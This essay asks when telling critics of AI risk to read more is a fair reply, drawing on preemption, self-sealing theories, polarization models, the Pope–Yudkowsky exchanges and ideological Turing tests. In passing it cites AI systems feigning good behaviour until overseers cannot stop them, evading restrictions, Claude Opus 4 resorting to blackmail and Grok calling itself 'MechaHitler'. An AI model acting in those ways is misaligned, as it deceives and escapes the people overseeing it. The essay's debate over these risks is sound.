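Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that the warning itself does almost nothing to discredit dissenters. He imagines asking a stranger for the time and hearing that it is two o'clock, though others may claim it is four. Anyone who heard this should trust the stranger less. Begby had already set such cases aside, because nobody has a motive to mislead people about the time, and he expects preemption to work best on subjects where people are known to be antagonistic. So Butzer turns to the US Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade. If a random passer-by says the decision was wrong and warns that others will defend it, the warning adds nothing to her poor credentials. If a professor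 of constitutional law says the same thing, her listener does have grounds to disregard people in the local bar, but those grounds come only from her expertise and would exist without the warning. If an equally eminent professor then disagrees with her, the warning is no help.

For example, suppose Smith is right nine times in ten on some question and Jones seven times in ten, their errors are independent, and a listener starts at even odds. When Smith makes a claim, she should give it a probability of 0.90, and if Jones then contradicts him, she should lower it to 0.79. But if Smith tells her at the outset that Jones will disagree, and she believes him, she should go straight to 0.79. When Jones does disagree, she doesn't change her estimate, as Begby predicts, but only because she has already given Jones's opinion its full weight.

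Butzer discusses an earlier, related criticism from Thomas Kelly. In his version, Smith and Jones are both experts, each ready to warn against the other, and a coin toss decides which one the listener meets first. If warnings worked as Begby says, what she ought to believe would depend on the coin toss, which Kelly finds close to absurd. He appeals to the principle that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what it is reasonable to believe. Butzer thinks this objection is weak, since someone who accepts Begby's view has a reason to reject the principle.

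In his 2024 reply, Begby conceded the coin-toss case and agreed that a warning is irrelevant if the listener already knows which expert is better. But he defended a third case, in which the listener has good reason to trust Smith and knows nothing about Jones, who seems sincere and credible. She learns from Smith's warning that Jones is unreliable, and without it she might have had to lower her confidence. Butzer again answers that she should have lowered her confidence a little as soon as she learned that somebody like Jones disagrees.

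That deals with being told that Jones disagrees, but not with being told that he is unreliable. If Smith knows that Jones is only guessing, and the listener can trust Smith about this, she should stay at 0.90. Begby distinguishes neutralising a piece of evidence from discrediting its source, and Butzer says his own discussion covers only neutralising. "They lack the background" discredits the source, so Butzer's objection doesn't directly apply to it. Whether the listener should accept the remark depends on Smith's basis for it. If he knows that Jones has never studied the subject, the remark is useful, and would be just as useful after Jones had spoken. If he is judging Jones by the disagreement, the listener would be counting Smith's opinion twice, which the independence requirement is meant to prevent.

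The cult leader's successful prediction also supports his doctrine less than it seems to. Anyone with a strange doctrine can correctly predict that outsiders will call it strange, whether or not the doctrine is true. For the same reason, the researcher's teacher deserves no extra credit for predicting that an engineer would mention the plug.

### Theories that explain their own critics

A theory can discredit outsiders without anyone issuing a warning, because it can already imply what is wrong with the people who reject it. *Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011), a study of pseudoscience that draws on work with Johan Braeckman, distinguishes two ways of shielding a theory from evidence or criticism. An immunizing strategy is an argument that defenders bring in from outside the theory, while an epistemic defence mechanism is a structural feature of the theory itself. Many astrologers word their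 predictions so loosely that some event will fit them. This is an immunizing strategy, because nothing in astrology requires it.

Freud attributed criticism of psychoanalysis to the critics' own repressions. He held that everyone represses certain wishes and that patients resist when an analyst brings those wishes to light. Critics have the same repressions, so on his account they will resist too, and their resistance finds it "easy to disguise itself as an intellectual rejection". An analyst who accepts this can treat an objection as a symptom instead of answering it. By the same reasoning, critics could judge psychoanalysis fairly only after analysis had dealt with their repressions, and no one need listen to their doubts until then. Boudry describes a close parallel in Scientology, whose members call themselves "Clears" and believe that outsiders, the "pre-clears", attack the Church because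 they have something to hide.

Telling a critic of AI risk to read the literature first is a mild way of discrediting outsiders in advance. But the critic can read about instrumental convergence without believing in it, and the reply is not part of the theory. Inferential distance would equally explain why outsiders balk at quantum mechanics. A safety researcher could stop using the reply without giving up any step of the argument for AI risk, whereas a Freudian who gave up the concept of resistance would have to give up much of Freud's theory. The AI argument does have a built-in defence in its last step, which says that a capable system could behave well until its overseers could no longer stop it. Anyone who accepts that step will find a system's good behaviour less reassuring, whether an insider or an outsider points it out.

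Boudry warns that it is often hard to tell a defender's strategy from a mechanism within the theory. Some parapsychologists blamed failed experiments on the presence of sceptics. Others have held that psychic powers avoid detection, and it is hard to say whether that is an excuse or part of the theory. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum insisted on separating psychoanalysis from the stubbornness of psychoanalysts. Boudry agrees that one should try, but doubts that anyone has the authority to say where a theory stops and its defenders' excuses begin. If people in AI safety came to learn "outsiders can't see it" along with the argument, it would likewise be unclear whether that claim was part of the argument or an excuse made by its defenders.

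None of this shows that a self-sealing theory is false. Boudry grants that if Freud had been right about the mind, his critics would have shown just the resistance he described. Ordinary science also protects its theories. The philosopher Imre Lakatos observed that every research programme surrounds its central claims with a belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which scientists adjust when a prediction fails. Distrust can be justified too, and Nguyen gives the example of an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise to power. Such a person would have been right to believe that most people were corrupt and out to undermine what he knew, even though his beliefs would have closely resembled those of someone in an echo chamber.

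People who hear that they secretly desire a parent will take offence whether or not it is true. Freud could therefore fairly say that their hostility did not refute him, but he couldn't also count it as evidence for his theory. He needed other evidence, and there psychoanalysis had worse problems. When people fell ill without having had the experiences that were supposed to cause neurosis, Freud appealed to a "quantitative factor" in their libido, which he admitted he could postulate only after the illness had appeared. Boudry, following Lakatos, asks whether an added hypothesis does anything except protect the theory, and this one apparently didn't.

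The argument about AI is more open to outside criticism than that. It also implies that systems trained to get results will sometimes get round restrictions in ways nobody wanted, and people can look for this behaviour in systems too weak to hide it. A sceptic with none of the background could still ask what they found.

### Distrust that nobody taught

Communities can also split without warnings, accusations or a theory about critics. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) starts from a dispute over Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. One group of doctors believes the infection can persist for years and treats it with long courses of antibiotics. Most doctors think these patients have something else and that the antibiotics may harm them. Both sides want the patients to recover and can read the same papers, yet one side regards the other as quacks, and the other thinks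 its critics are swayed by industry.

The model simulates a group of 2 to 20 scientists who choose between two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works slightly more often, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those above 0.5 try B several times and report the results to the whole group. Those below 0.5 use A, which produces no new information.

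If the scientists took every report at face value, they would update by Bayes' rule. O'Connor and Weatherall use a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey that allows for doubt about whether the reported evidence is real:

P_f(H) = P_i(H | E) × P_f(E) + P_i(H | not E) × P_f(not E)

H is the hypothesis that B is better, E is the reported evidence, and the subscripts mark a scientist's initial and final probabilities. She works out what she would believe if the report were true and what she would believe if it were false, then averages the two according to how far she trusts the report. That trust depends on how close her belief is to the reporter's:

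P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P_i(E))

Here d is the distance between two scientists' beliefs, and m sets how quickly distrust grows with that distance. When the two agree exactly, d is 0 and the scientist who receives the report treats the reported evidence, E, as certain. Once d × m reaches 1, the report has no effect on her, and she gives E the same probability as before the report. If m is 2, this happens when their beliefs are half the scale apart.

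In one example, a believer who is 0.6 confident that B is better than A tries B ten times, sees seven successes and rises to 0.88. A sceptic at 0.3 hears the same result. If she took it at face value, she would rise to 0.68 and start trying B herself. Because she discounts it, she rises only to 0.45 and stays with A. Both moved in the right direction, but the gap between them grew from 0.30 to 0.43, so she will discount the next result more heavily.

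Without the discount, every simulated group reached a consensus, usually the correct one. With it, half the runs ended in stable polarisation, 40 per cent in true consensus and 10 per cent in false consensus. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since they depend on the settings chosen and a single permanent holdout is enough for a run to count as polarised. The more robust finding is that greater distrust produced more polarisation and left more scientists with the false belief. When m was 1, so that nobody completely ignored a colleague, the groups always agreed eventually but took two or three times as long.

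They also tried a harsher version, in which a scientist treats a report from a colleague with sufficiently different beliefs as evidence for the opposite, as one would treat a report from a malicious critic. This usually left more of the group in error. But the groups split nearly as often when scientists merely ignored such colleagues, so dismissing critics as lacking the background can be enough to divide a group. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, a 2018 follow-up model, gives each scientist several beliefs and bases trust on all of them, much as Elga's Ann discounts Beth on abortion because they disagree about souls and rights.

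The model shows the damage done by treating disagreement as a measure of unreliability, and either side of the debate about AI can make that mistake. People who worry about AI might find the model flattering, since the scientists who believe in B and test it are right, and the doubters go wrong by ignoring them. But O'Connor and Weatherall built the model so that B is better, and their scientists share honest results from repeated trials, whereas nobody can run repeated trials of humanity losing control to an AI system.

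Some sources do deserve less trust than others. The American tobacco companies set up a research committee in 1954 that selectively shared misleading results about smoking, and scientists did better to discount it. O'Connor and Weatherall cite another model in which people learn whom to consult from each source's track record, and it works well. They also suggest becoming wary of sources whose data persistently differ from most others'. Applied to opinions, this rule would count against any small group with an unusual view, including AI-risk researchers. For Lyme disease, they propose that a neutral group review the evidence, in the hope that each side will trust people whose beliefs are closer to its own.

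Nguyen also thinks trust has to come before evidence. His example is Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father groomed him from childhood to lead the movement. At college almost everyone shunned Black, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, began inviting him to Shabbat dinners. After Stevenson slowly earned his trust, Black left the movement and spent years working out what he believed.

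## Asking which background is missing and what it would change

When the researcher tells the engineer to read about instrumental convergence first, she can ask him four questions to judge that response, without needing a theory of his community.

1. What exactly am I missing?
2. Where can I find it?
3. How long would it take me to learn?
4. Which step of my objection does it defeat?

At the talk he answered the first question by naming instrumental convergence, and more or less answered the second, since she could look the term up. He never said how long the reading would take, and he didn't answer the fourth question when she asked it. He could have explained in half a minute that her objection assumes the system would let somebody reach the breaker, and that instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt that. She could then have disputed his answer.

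The fourth question matters most because its answer can turn out to be false. If he tells her that a certain essay explains how a system could keep people away from the breaker, she can read it and find that it doesn't, whereas no amount of reading will show that he was wrong to say only that she needs more background. She also has to give reasons for her objection. If it is just that the subject sounds like science fiction, it has no steps for him to refute, and he can fairly ask her to say more before he recommends anything.

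The second and third questions are about how much effort it would take her to acquire the missing background. She can easily read a page before objecting again, and perhaps a book. If she would need several years of research, she will probably never do it, and he is in effect asking her to take his word. He may be right to ask for that trust, because people can't write down everything they know, but he should admit that he is asking for it.

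### A correction that passes

Suppose a critic in autumn 2026 argues that AI systems won't outwit anybody because they can't cope with anything unfamiliar. As evidence she cites ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation behind the test, announced at the launch in March that humans scored 100 per cent and frontier AI 0.26 per cent. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the accompanying paper, puts the AI scores below 1 per cent and explains that the designers kept out language and outside knowledge so that players can't rely on what they have already learned.

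Her figures are out of date. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and determines what the model can carry over from one move to the next. With a second harness, which uses memory features OpenAI designed for the model, it scored 99.9 per cent. Somebody who sends the critic this page can answer all four questions well. She is missing six months of results, she can find them through one link, they take five minutes to read, and they refute her claim that AI systems fail at unfamiliar games that ordinary people can solve.

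The rest of her argument may still hold. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. She could base her case on those points instead. Her mistake is also weak evidence of how well she understands AI, because ARC Prize itself had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels.

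The person who corrects her may be missing something too. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol had used the standard harness, so the scores came from different tests, and The Next Web had printed the comparison without saying so. The like-for-like scores are 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol. That is still a very large improvement, but a critic who knew about the harnesses could correct her corrector just as quickly.

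### Pope's objections to Yudkowsky

Real disputes are messier, even between people who both know the field. In 2023 Yudkowsky told the hosts of the podcast *Bankless* that AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope, who called himself an "alignment insider", answered the interview claim by claim on LessWrong. Yudkowsky first commented that the post was "kinda long". He asked which part Pope considered strongest, to see whether it held up, and wondered why Pope had answered an obviously simplified, off-the-cuff interview when more detailed arguments existed elsewhere.

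Asking for the strongest point implies nothing about what Pope knew, so it is not an appeal to missing background. Some commenters found it insulting, while others thought it a reasonable request from someone with many critics. Its main drawback is that it tests only the point the critic picks.

The complaint about the podcast does imply that Pope had skipped something, but at first Yudkowsky didn't say what. He then suggested that Pope pick one item from "A List of Lethalities", his long list of reasons to expect disaster, and respond to that. That suggestion answers the first three questions well, because the list is public and anyone can read one item in minutes. It doesn't answer the fourth. Pope had also already done what Yudkowsky suggested, in a post about item 16 published seven months earlier.

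In item 16, Yudkowsky argues that even if developers train a system on exactly the right measure of success, the system may not adopt it as its goal. His example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who don't explicitly pursue that.

Pope thinks the example teaches almost nothing about AI. Evolution could change only the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process and its rewards, while gradient descent, the usual method for training AI systems, directly adjusts the network that makes the decisions. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not reward them for caring about it, whereas an AI system will probably acquire a concept of human values during training. Finally, each person learns from scratch, so early and modern humans are different learners trained on different experiences. Pope expects such learners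 to differ more than one trained system does when its circumstances change.

Pope may be wrong about all this, but he had clearly read item 16, so the claim that he lacked this background fails. Yudkowsky could have named something the earlier post missed, but he didn't discuss that post in the exchange.

He had a point about the podcast, because refuting a simplified argument does not refute the detailed one. But many people heard only the simplified version, and a reply to it is useful to them. One commenter noted that nobody on the podcast had mentioned the list, so an ordinary listener would not have known to look for it. Pope had another reason to answer the simplified version. He said his post on item 16 had drawn less than 5 per cent as many comments in seven months as his podcast reply drew in a day. If insiders ask for answers to the detailed arguments but mainly discuss answers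 to the simple ones, critics will learn to answer the simple ones.

When Pope had to choose his strongest point, he named his section on self-improvement, though he most wanted a response on evolution. In the interview, Yudkowsky had used the rapid progress of Go-playing programs to suggest that AI could pass human abilities quickly. He remarked that this progress had happened without a system that "gets smarter as you run it", as people do over their lives. Pope had called this wrong, arguing that AI models get smarter throughout their training. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood the claim, which was that GPT-4, once trained, does not get smarter each time somebody runs a copy of it.

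This time the appeal to missing context meets every test. Pope was missing the intended meaning of one phrase, and Yudkowsky supplied it immediately, in one sentence. That meaning refuted a specific step in Pope's argument, because what happens during training has no bearing on what happens when people run the finished model. Pope admitted that the intended reading had never occurred to him, since he thinks of a person's lifelong learning and one run of a finished model as completely different things. He added the correction to his post.

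He also kept his conclusion and gave a new argument for it. Developers can already build systems that learn while in use. DeepMind could have made AlphaGo Zero, its self-taught Go program, update itself after every move, but chose to update it only between games. Some researchers build systems that learn continuously, and these systems don't need dramatically less data. OpenAI could make GPT-4 learn continuously too, but this would cost more and let users corrupt the model with bad data. Pope concluded that AI systems are merely worse than people at this kind of learning, and that fixing the weakness won't suddenly make them surpass human abilities.

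A critic who keeps his conclusion after every correction could be as closed to argument as any insider. Pope doesn't seem to be, because his new argument addresses what Yudkowsky meant, and somebody could refute it by building a continuous learner that leapt ahead. Still, he should have become slightly less confident, by the same rule he applies to Yudkowsky elsewhere in the post. There he criticises Yudkowsky for talking as if Yudkowsky's own mistakes would make the problem harder, and says that someone who finds an error in one of several arguments for a conclusion should, on average, trust the conclusion less.

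Yudkowsky ended his correction with "And that's that, I guess." If the point a critic chose as his best rests on a misreading, readers have some reason to expect less of his others. But the section on evolution didn't depend on the phrase Pope had misread, and it was the part he most wanted Yudkowsky to answer. Another LessWrong member replied to the whole post, and Pope returned to the subject in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted sudden jump in what AI systems can do, and some people cite the rapid rise of human civilisation as a precedent. Pope argues that humans advanced suddenly because they became able to pass on what they learned, nearly all of which had previously been lost. AI developers don't discard what their systems learn, so he expects no similar jump.

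### The 2025 book and its supplement

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for general readers. It argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, the AI will kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) responded in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they would like to engage with their critics, but that there is "no standard argument to respond to, no single text" that unites people in AI safety. They chose the book as the nearest thing to one. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an obvious interest in whether the book is right. They begin by noting that their critics expect the company's work to destroy the world.

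Many respectable fields have no standard text, and a critic can always answer a named author. The lack of a standard text becomes a problem when a defender dismisses every answer by pointing to some other version of the argument. Barnett and colleagues were right to choose one version and say which it was.

They complain that the book relies on stories where it needs evidence. Its main chapter on why AI systems would acquire the wrong goals has a roughly 800-word fictional dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary company, but almost no research on real systems. They also object to the comparison with evolution and, like Pope, point out that gradient descent has much finer control than natural selection.

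One reply to such complaints is that nobody can fit the whole case into a short book. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, gave this reply to another reviewer, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent. Harms calls the book "101-level" and says its authors kept it short on purpose. Harms's essay contains both a poor appeal to missing background and a good one.

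Harms gives the poor one in reply to the charge that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident. He says they became pessimistic after years of looking for solutions without finding any, and that the blogger has "approximately no knowledge of the experiences and priors" that led them there. The blogger can't look up their experience, and it would take him years to get his own. Their experience also wouldn't defeat any step of his argument. Harms more or less accepts this. He says the book argues for its title claim, not for a level of confidence in it, and that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is making a mistake.

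That is candid, but it doesn't answer the charge of overconfidence, because readers who can't see the grounds for near-certainty can only trust the authors about it. One commenter suggested that the book should have warned readers of this at the start. *Resources for Introduction*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, instead describes the book as written "to stand on its own and to cover the entire core argument". The two descriptions are compatible if the core argument supports serious worry and only the authors' experience supports near-certainty. But the title says that everyone dies, so readers may reasonably expect the book to explain why the authors are so sure.

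Harms does much better on evolution. The blogger had complained that the book relies on the analogy without addressing the differences between evolution and AI training. Harms concedes that the main text does not explore them fully, then points to a passage in the online supplement that makes the case without mentioning evolution. In that passage, someone trains an AI to paint a barn red. The AI could end up caring about red barns, but it could equally end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks, since any of these would get the barn painted. The passage takes a minute to read, and it refutes the claim that the case depends on evolution.

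The blogger had already read the passage, which he quoted in his review and answered with five differences between evolution and reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a system for its results. He had missed the passage's purpose, so telling him to read the supplement would have achieved nothing. Harms explained how the passage bore on the blogger's objection and then discussed all five differences anyway. One was that evolution never tried to prepare humans for contraception, while developers deliberately train AI systems to behave well in new situations. Harms agreed that this matters and gives some hope, but doubted that developers would foresee the situations that future technology creates. Another was that evolution selected organisms for fitness, not for caring about fitness. Harms replied that the same is true of AI training, which rewards what a system does, not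 what it cares about.

Harms was missing some context himself. The blogger had estimated a 70 per cent chance that RLHF, which rewards a model for answers that people approve of, would prevent catastrophe without any special effort. Harms argued at length that developers might hardly use RLHF to build a superintelligence. Another reader pointed out that by RLHF the blogger had probably meant current training methods in general. Harms added a note saying that he could have checked, and that much of his section might fail because of the mistake. He had misread the term even though he had talked to the blogger and agreed a paraphrase of the argument with him.

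### What the supplement answers

Yudkowsky and Soares end each printed chapter with a code that links to the online supplement, which MIRI arranged to match the chapters. They say they did not design it to be read from end to end, and they recommend it to people with a specific question. Telling a critic to "read the supplement" is therefore a poor answer, though a link to a specific page may be a good one.

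Barnett and colleagues did use the supplement. They discuss six cases it offers as signs of "alien drives" in current systems, including Claude Opus 4 engaging in blackmail and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They reply that these are recognisably human kinds of bad behaviour and so count against the idea that AI systems have alien motives. Whether or not this reply is right, it shows that they had read the material. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum did better than accuse them of ignorance, by arguing that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would also be dangerous, so the motives need not be alien.

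Their essay does not discuss the supplement's page on evolution, MIRI's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. There MIRI accepts the difference that Pope and Barnett and colleagues describe, but draws the opposite conclusion. MIRI argues that natural selection favoured simple solutions because it had to build a whole brain from a small genome. Early humans did better if they looked like good friends, and the simplest way to achieve that was to make them friendly. A model trained by gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly conversation without being friendly, much as it can predict what a drunk person will say without being drunk.

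An insider could fairly tell Barnett and colleagues that they had missed this page, which addresses their own premise and takes a quarter of an hour to read. It weakens one step in their argument, the inference that finer control over a network makes its motives more predictable. It doesn't answer their argument that human learning resembles gradient descent more than evolution does, or their argument that people brought up to think lending at interest immoral nearly always come to believe it. It also doesn't answer Pope's point that early and modern humans are separately trained learners. And it doesn't provide the evidence Barnett and colleagues ask for, since MIRI presents the contrast between the two processes as a suspicion.

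The objection was not new by then. A later post, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, links to several earlier criticisms of the evolution analogy. Readers who know about the supplement can also remain unpersuaded. A reviewer for the legal and security site Lawfare mentions the "extensive online resources to address objections" but still finds the central thesis unproven, because Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

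When somebody copied the essay by Barnett and colleagues to the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that Yudkowsky had anticipated the insistence on empirical evidence in his early writings, and linked to a page about "logical rudeness". The commenter identified a text and where to find it, but Yudkowsky could have anticipated the objection without answering it. Another commenter argued directly that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence from current systems is weak evidence that it won't appear later. Readers can follow that argument without background reading and can see which step it disputes. Barnett and colleagues had already partly answered it, since they ask only for a theory that makes some testable prediction about the systems that come before superintelligence, not for proof from a superintelligence that does not exist.

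### Required reading that keeps moving

A critic who followed these disputes might feel that she could never read enough. Yudkowsky referred a critic of the podcast to the list. Pope had answered an item on the list, and few people discussed his answer. A critic of the book can be told that it is only an introduction, and one who has also read the supplement can be told that he lacks the authors' years of experience. Yudkowsky, Harms and various commenters each recommended what seemed relevant to them, and most of their recommendations were reasonable on their own. But the critic has to satisfy all of them, and nobody has to say when she has done enough.

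It is often fair to ask a critic to read something new. The objection may have changed, as Pope's did after Yudkowsky corrected him, and a new claim about continuous learning may call for different sources. The facts may have changed, as they did with ARC-AGI-3 between March and September. Or an insider may have written a better answer. MIRI's page on evolution would be good to send Pope now, but it would be wrong to say that he lacked this background in 2023, because MIRI had not yet published it.

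Recommending more reading is less fair, and becomes the self-sealing defence, when the critic repeats the same objection and the insider replies with another title without saying what she got wrong about the last one. He should instead become less sure that she lacks background each time she reads a text and still objects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the researcher is 80 per cent sure that the engineer objects only because she lacks background. If he is right, he thinks, each text he recommends has a 70 per cent chance of removing the objection. If he is wrong, reading won't remove it. When she has read one text and still objects, his 80 per cent should fall to 55. After a second it should be 26, and after a third it should be 10. If he is still 80 per cent sure after the third, he never treated the reading as a test. His confidence should fall more slowly if the texts all cover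 the same ground, since the later ones then have less chance of helping.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that their book covers the entire core argument, which usefully limits how much a critic must read. A critic who has read it can reject that argument without reading everything else they have published, and anyone who thinks a page of the supplement would change her mind can send her that page. The researcher could make the engineer a similar offer by choosing, before she starts reading, one text he is willing to defend. If she still believes after reading it that somebody would pull the breaker, he would have to show her which passage answers her objection or concede that none does.

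## Testing whether the critic already has the background

If the researcher accepts only agreement as proof that the engineer has understood the text he chose, she can't prove it while she disagrees, however much she reads. She needs a test that a person can pass while still thinking the argument is wrong, just as an atheist can do well in a theology exam.

### Passing as a physicist

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, first interviewed physicists about gravitational waves in 1972. From the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences and workshops for about ten years, and found that he could join in their technical conversations, though he couldn't do their calculations, help build their detectors or contribute to their papers. He called this interactional expertise, the mastery of a field's language and reasoning without the ability to do its research. In *An 'Imitation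 Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), he notes that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects are in a similar position.

Collins tested himself with the help of a gravitational-wave physicist, who wrote seven technical questions. Collins and another physicist from the field answered them, and nine more specialists received both sets of answers without names, knowing that one set was his. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported that he had "fooled" the judges, but Collins insists that it was no hoax and that he understood the subject.

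The result is hard to interpret on its own, because nobody without the background took the test. Perhaps anyone with a good textbook would have left the judges unsure. Collins ran a better version in 2015, after years of less contact with the field. He answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three other physicists from the same department and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers saw the 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1 ("does not know") to 4 ("knows"), so the maximum score per person was 32.

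| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from two ordinary social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 19 |

The other physicists were astronomers and astrophysicists. The best of them had spent years going to seminars on gravitational waves and reading papers for review committees, but as a group they barely beat the social scientists. The last column shows that the ordinary social scientists could hardly tell the specialists from anyone else, so people without the background can't grade a test of it.

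Collins has run similar games on other subjects. Blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. He thinks this is because blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about seeing. Similarly, safety researchers have probably heard about the breaker many times, while the engineer has heard their argument once.

### Passing as an opponent

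In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a similar test for political disagreements, called the ideological Turing test. According to EA Forum's *Ideological Turing test*, a person passes if she can state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters do. In practice, she passes if they believe she is one of them.

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment in which 902 Democrats and Republicans wrote at least 100 words on why they supported a party, with a random half pretending to belong to the other one. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and guessed which were genuine. Both groups could earn money by doing well. The readers did no better than chance, even with statements supposedly from their own party, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Strong partisans pretended as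 well as moderates did.

The parties may understand each other well, or a 100-word statement may be too easy to fake. One commenter pointed out that anyone can write "I am a Republican" and that a paragraph isn't much harder. A statistical model correctly classified statements as real or fake about 70 per cent of the time, so the fakes did differ in ways that human readers missed. The readers also couldn't ask questions. When nearly everyone passes a test, passing it is weak evidence that somebody knows the subject.

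Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, used a finer measure. They recruited 600 people on opposite sides of arguments about Covid-19 vaccines, Brexit and veganism. Each gave three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how far they agreed with these reasons, without knowing which side had written them. An imitated reason passed if people who held that position agreed with it at least as much as they did, on average, with their own side's reasons. About 54 per cent of the imitations passed on vaccines, 64 per cent on Brexit and 71 per cent on veganism.

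Brand and colleagues had also set a fixed pass mark in advance, which required raters to choose "agree" or "strongly agree". Only 32 per cent of the reasons that vegans wrote for eating animal products met it, while 71 per cent met the other standard. The vegans had imitated their opponents quite well, but non-vegans were lukewarm even about reasons from other non-vegans, so a fair test has to include genuine answers for comparison.

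People do worse in some studies. For *The straw man effect* (2022), Mike Yeomans asked both sides of the American health-care debate for the most common arguments for and against Obamacare. According to Experimental History, they weren't good at imitating each other. The difference may be due to the subject, or to how performance was measured, since Yeomans used language-processing software to look for biases and blind spots.

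Brand and colleagues expected people who often researched a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, to pass more often, but neither group did. Vegans and vaccine refusers, who presumably hear more from the majority than the majority hears from them, had no advantage either. The result with blind people may therefore not carry over to arguments.

### Taking people's word for it

If time spent researching a topic doesn't predict whether people can state the other side's case, asking critics how much they have read is a poor substitute for testing them. Field's survey has this weakness, though it is otherwise good evidence that many AI experts lack the background. His respondents rated their own familiarity with each concept, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Someone could misunderstand instrumental convergence but claim to know it well, or understand it and be too modest to say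 so.

Still, the gaps are too large to be explained by modesty. While 47 per cent said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, only 8 per cent said the same of coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Field also suspects that experts already interested in safety were more likely to answer, which would make the gap wider in the profession as a whole.

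It is much less clear whether the gap explains the scepticism, because people who already worry about AI may go into safety research and learn its vocabulary there. Field found that academics averaged 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57 on a five-point scale, where 5 is strong agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated. Suppose that nearly all the safety researchers, about 9 per cent of the sample, know instrumental convergence well, and that familiarity is unrelated to worry within either group. On a rough calculation, the sample as a whole would still show a correlation of about 0.2, close to the 0.23 that Field found.

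The evidence on the engineer's objection is somewhat stronger. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and about four of them agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. Without the safety researchers, who nearly all rejected the statement, between a fifth and a quarter of these better-informed respondents would agree. That is still well below the 41 per cent among everyone else, but the difference depends on about four people's answers.

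A critic can also state his background in advance. A doctoral student in AI safety argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that effective altruists should put little trust in one another's judgement, in the movement's leaders or in LessWrong. He began by saying that he did technical safety research, had read Yudkowsky's long series of essays and thought most of them good, put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent, and had made most of his recent friends in the movement. He wanted to keep readers from blaming his criticism on inferential distance. One of his complaints was that safety researchers avoid peer review partly because they think ordinary reviewers lack the background. His own argument that advanced AI would probably kill everyone under certain conditions had passed peer review.

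Readers mostly argued with his claims, though several agreed with much of the post. One pointed out that academics complain about peer review too, and another that conventional wisdom, which he wanted people to trust, had once included the acceptance of slavery. The most popular comment concerned a paper of his own that he thought the community had wrongly neglected. The paper proves that a certain kind of agent will not aim to kill everyone if one setting is high enough. The commenter, who had read the paper and put another of his on a syllabus, replied that his summary hid assumptions that made the theorem much less useful. One was that a human with access to the truth about the universe guides the agent. He answered that the paper assumes nothing about the human, who could be a two-year-old. The commenter noted his objection but kept the criticism, and conceded that very few people in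 the community had the background to assess such a paper.

That was a real argument about a theorem, and the credentials may have helped to start it, though nobody knows how readers would have treated the same post without them. But only the reading and the research bear on what he knew. His friendships and his 10 per cent show whose side he was on. The engineer couldn't offer either of those, and neither could an outsider who had read all the same material but put the danger at one in a thousand.

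### A blind test for an AI-risk dispute

The engineer could instead show what she knows, in a test that borrows from Collins and from Brand and colleagues.

1. She and the researcher agree which claim they dispute and which version of the argument counts, for example the four-step argument about losing control.
2. Before anyone writes, they fix the pass mark and agree what a pass will mean.
3. She writes the insiders' argument in about 500 words, including their best reply to her point about the breaker, and answers a few questions she hasn't seen before.
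4. Several safety researchers do the same, and so do several engineers who have never studied the subject.
5. Somebody outside the dispute removes the names, tidies the spelling and shuffles the entries.
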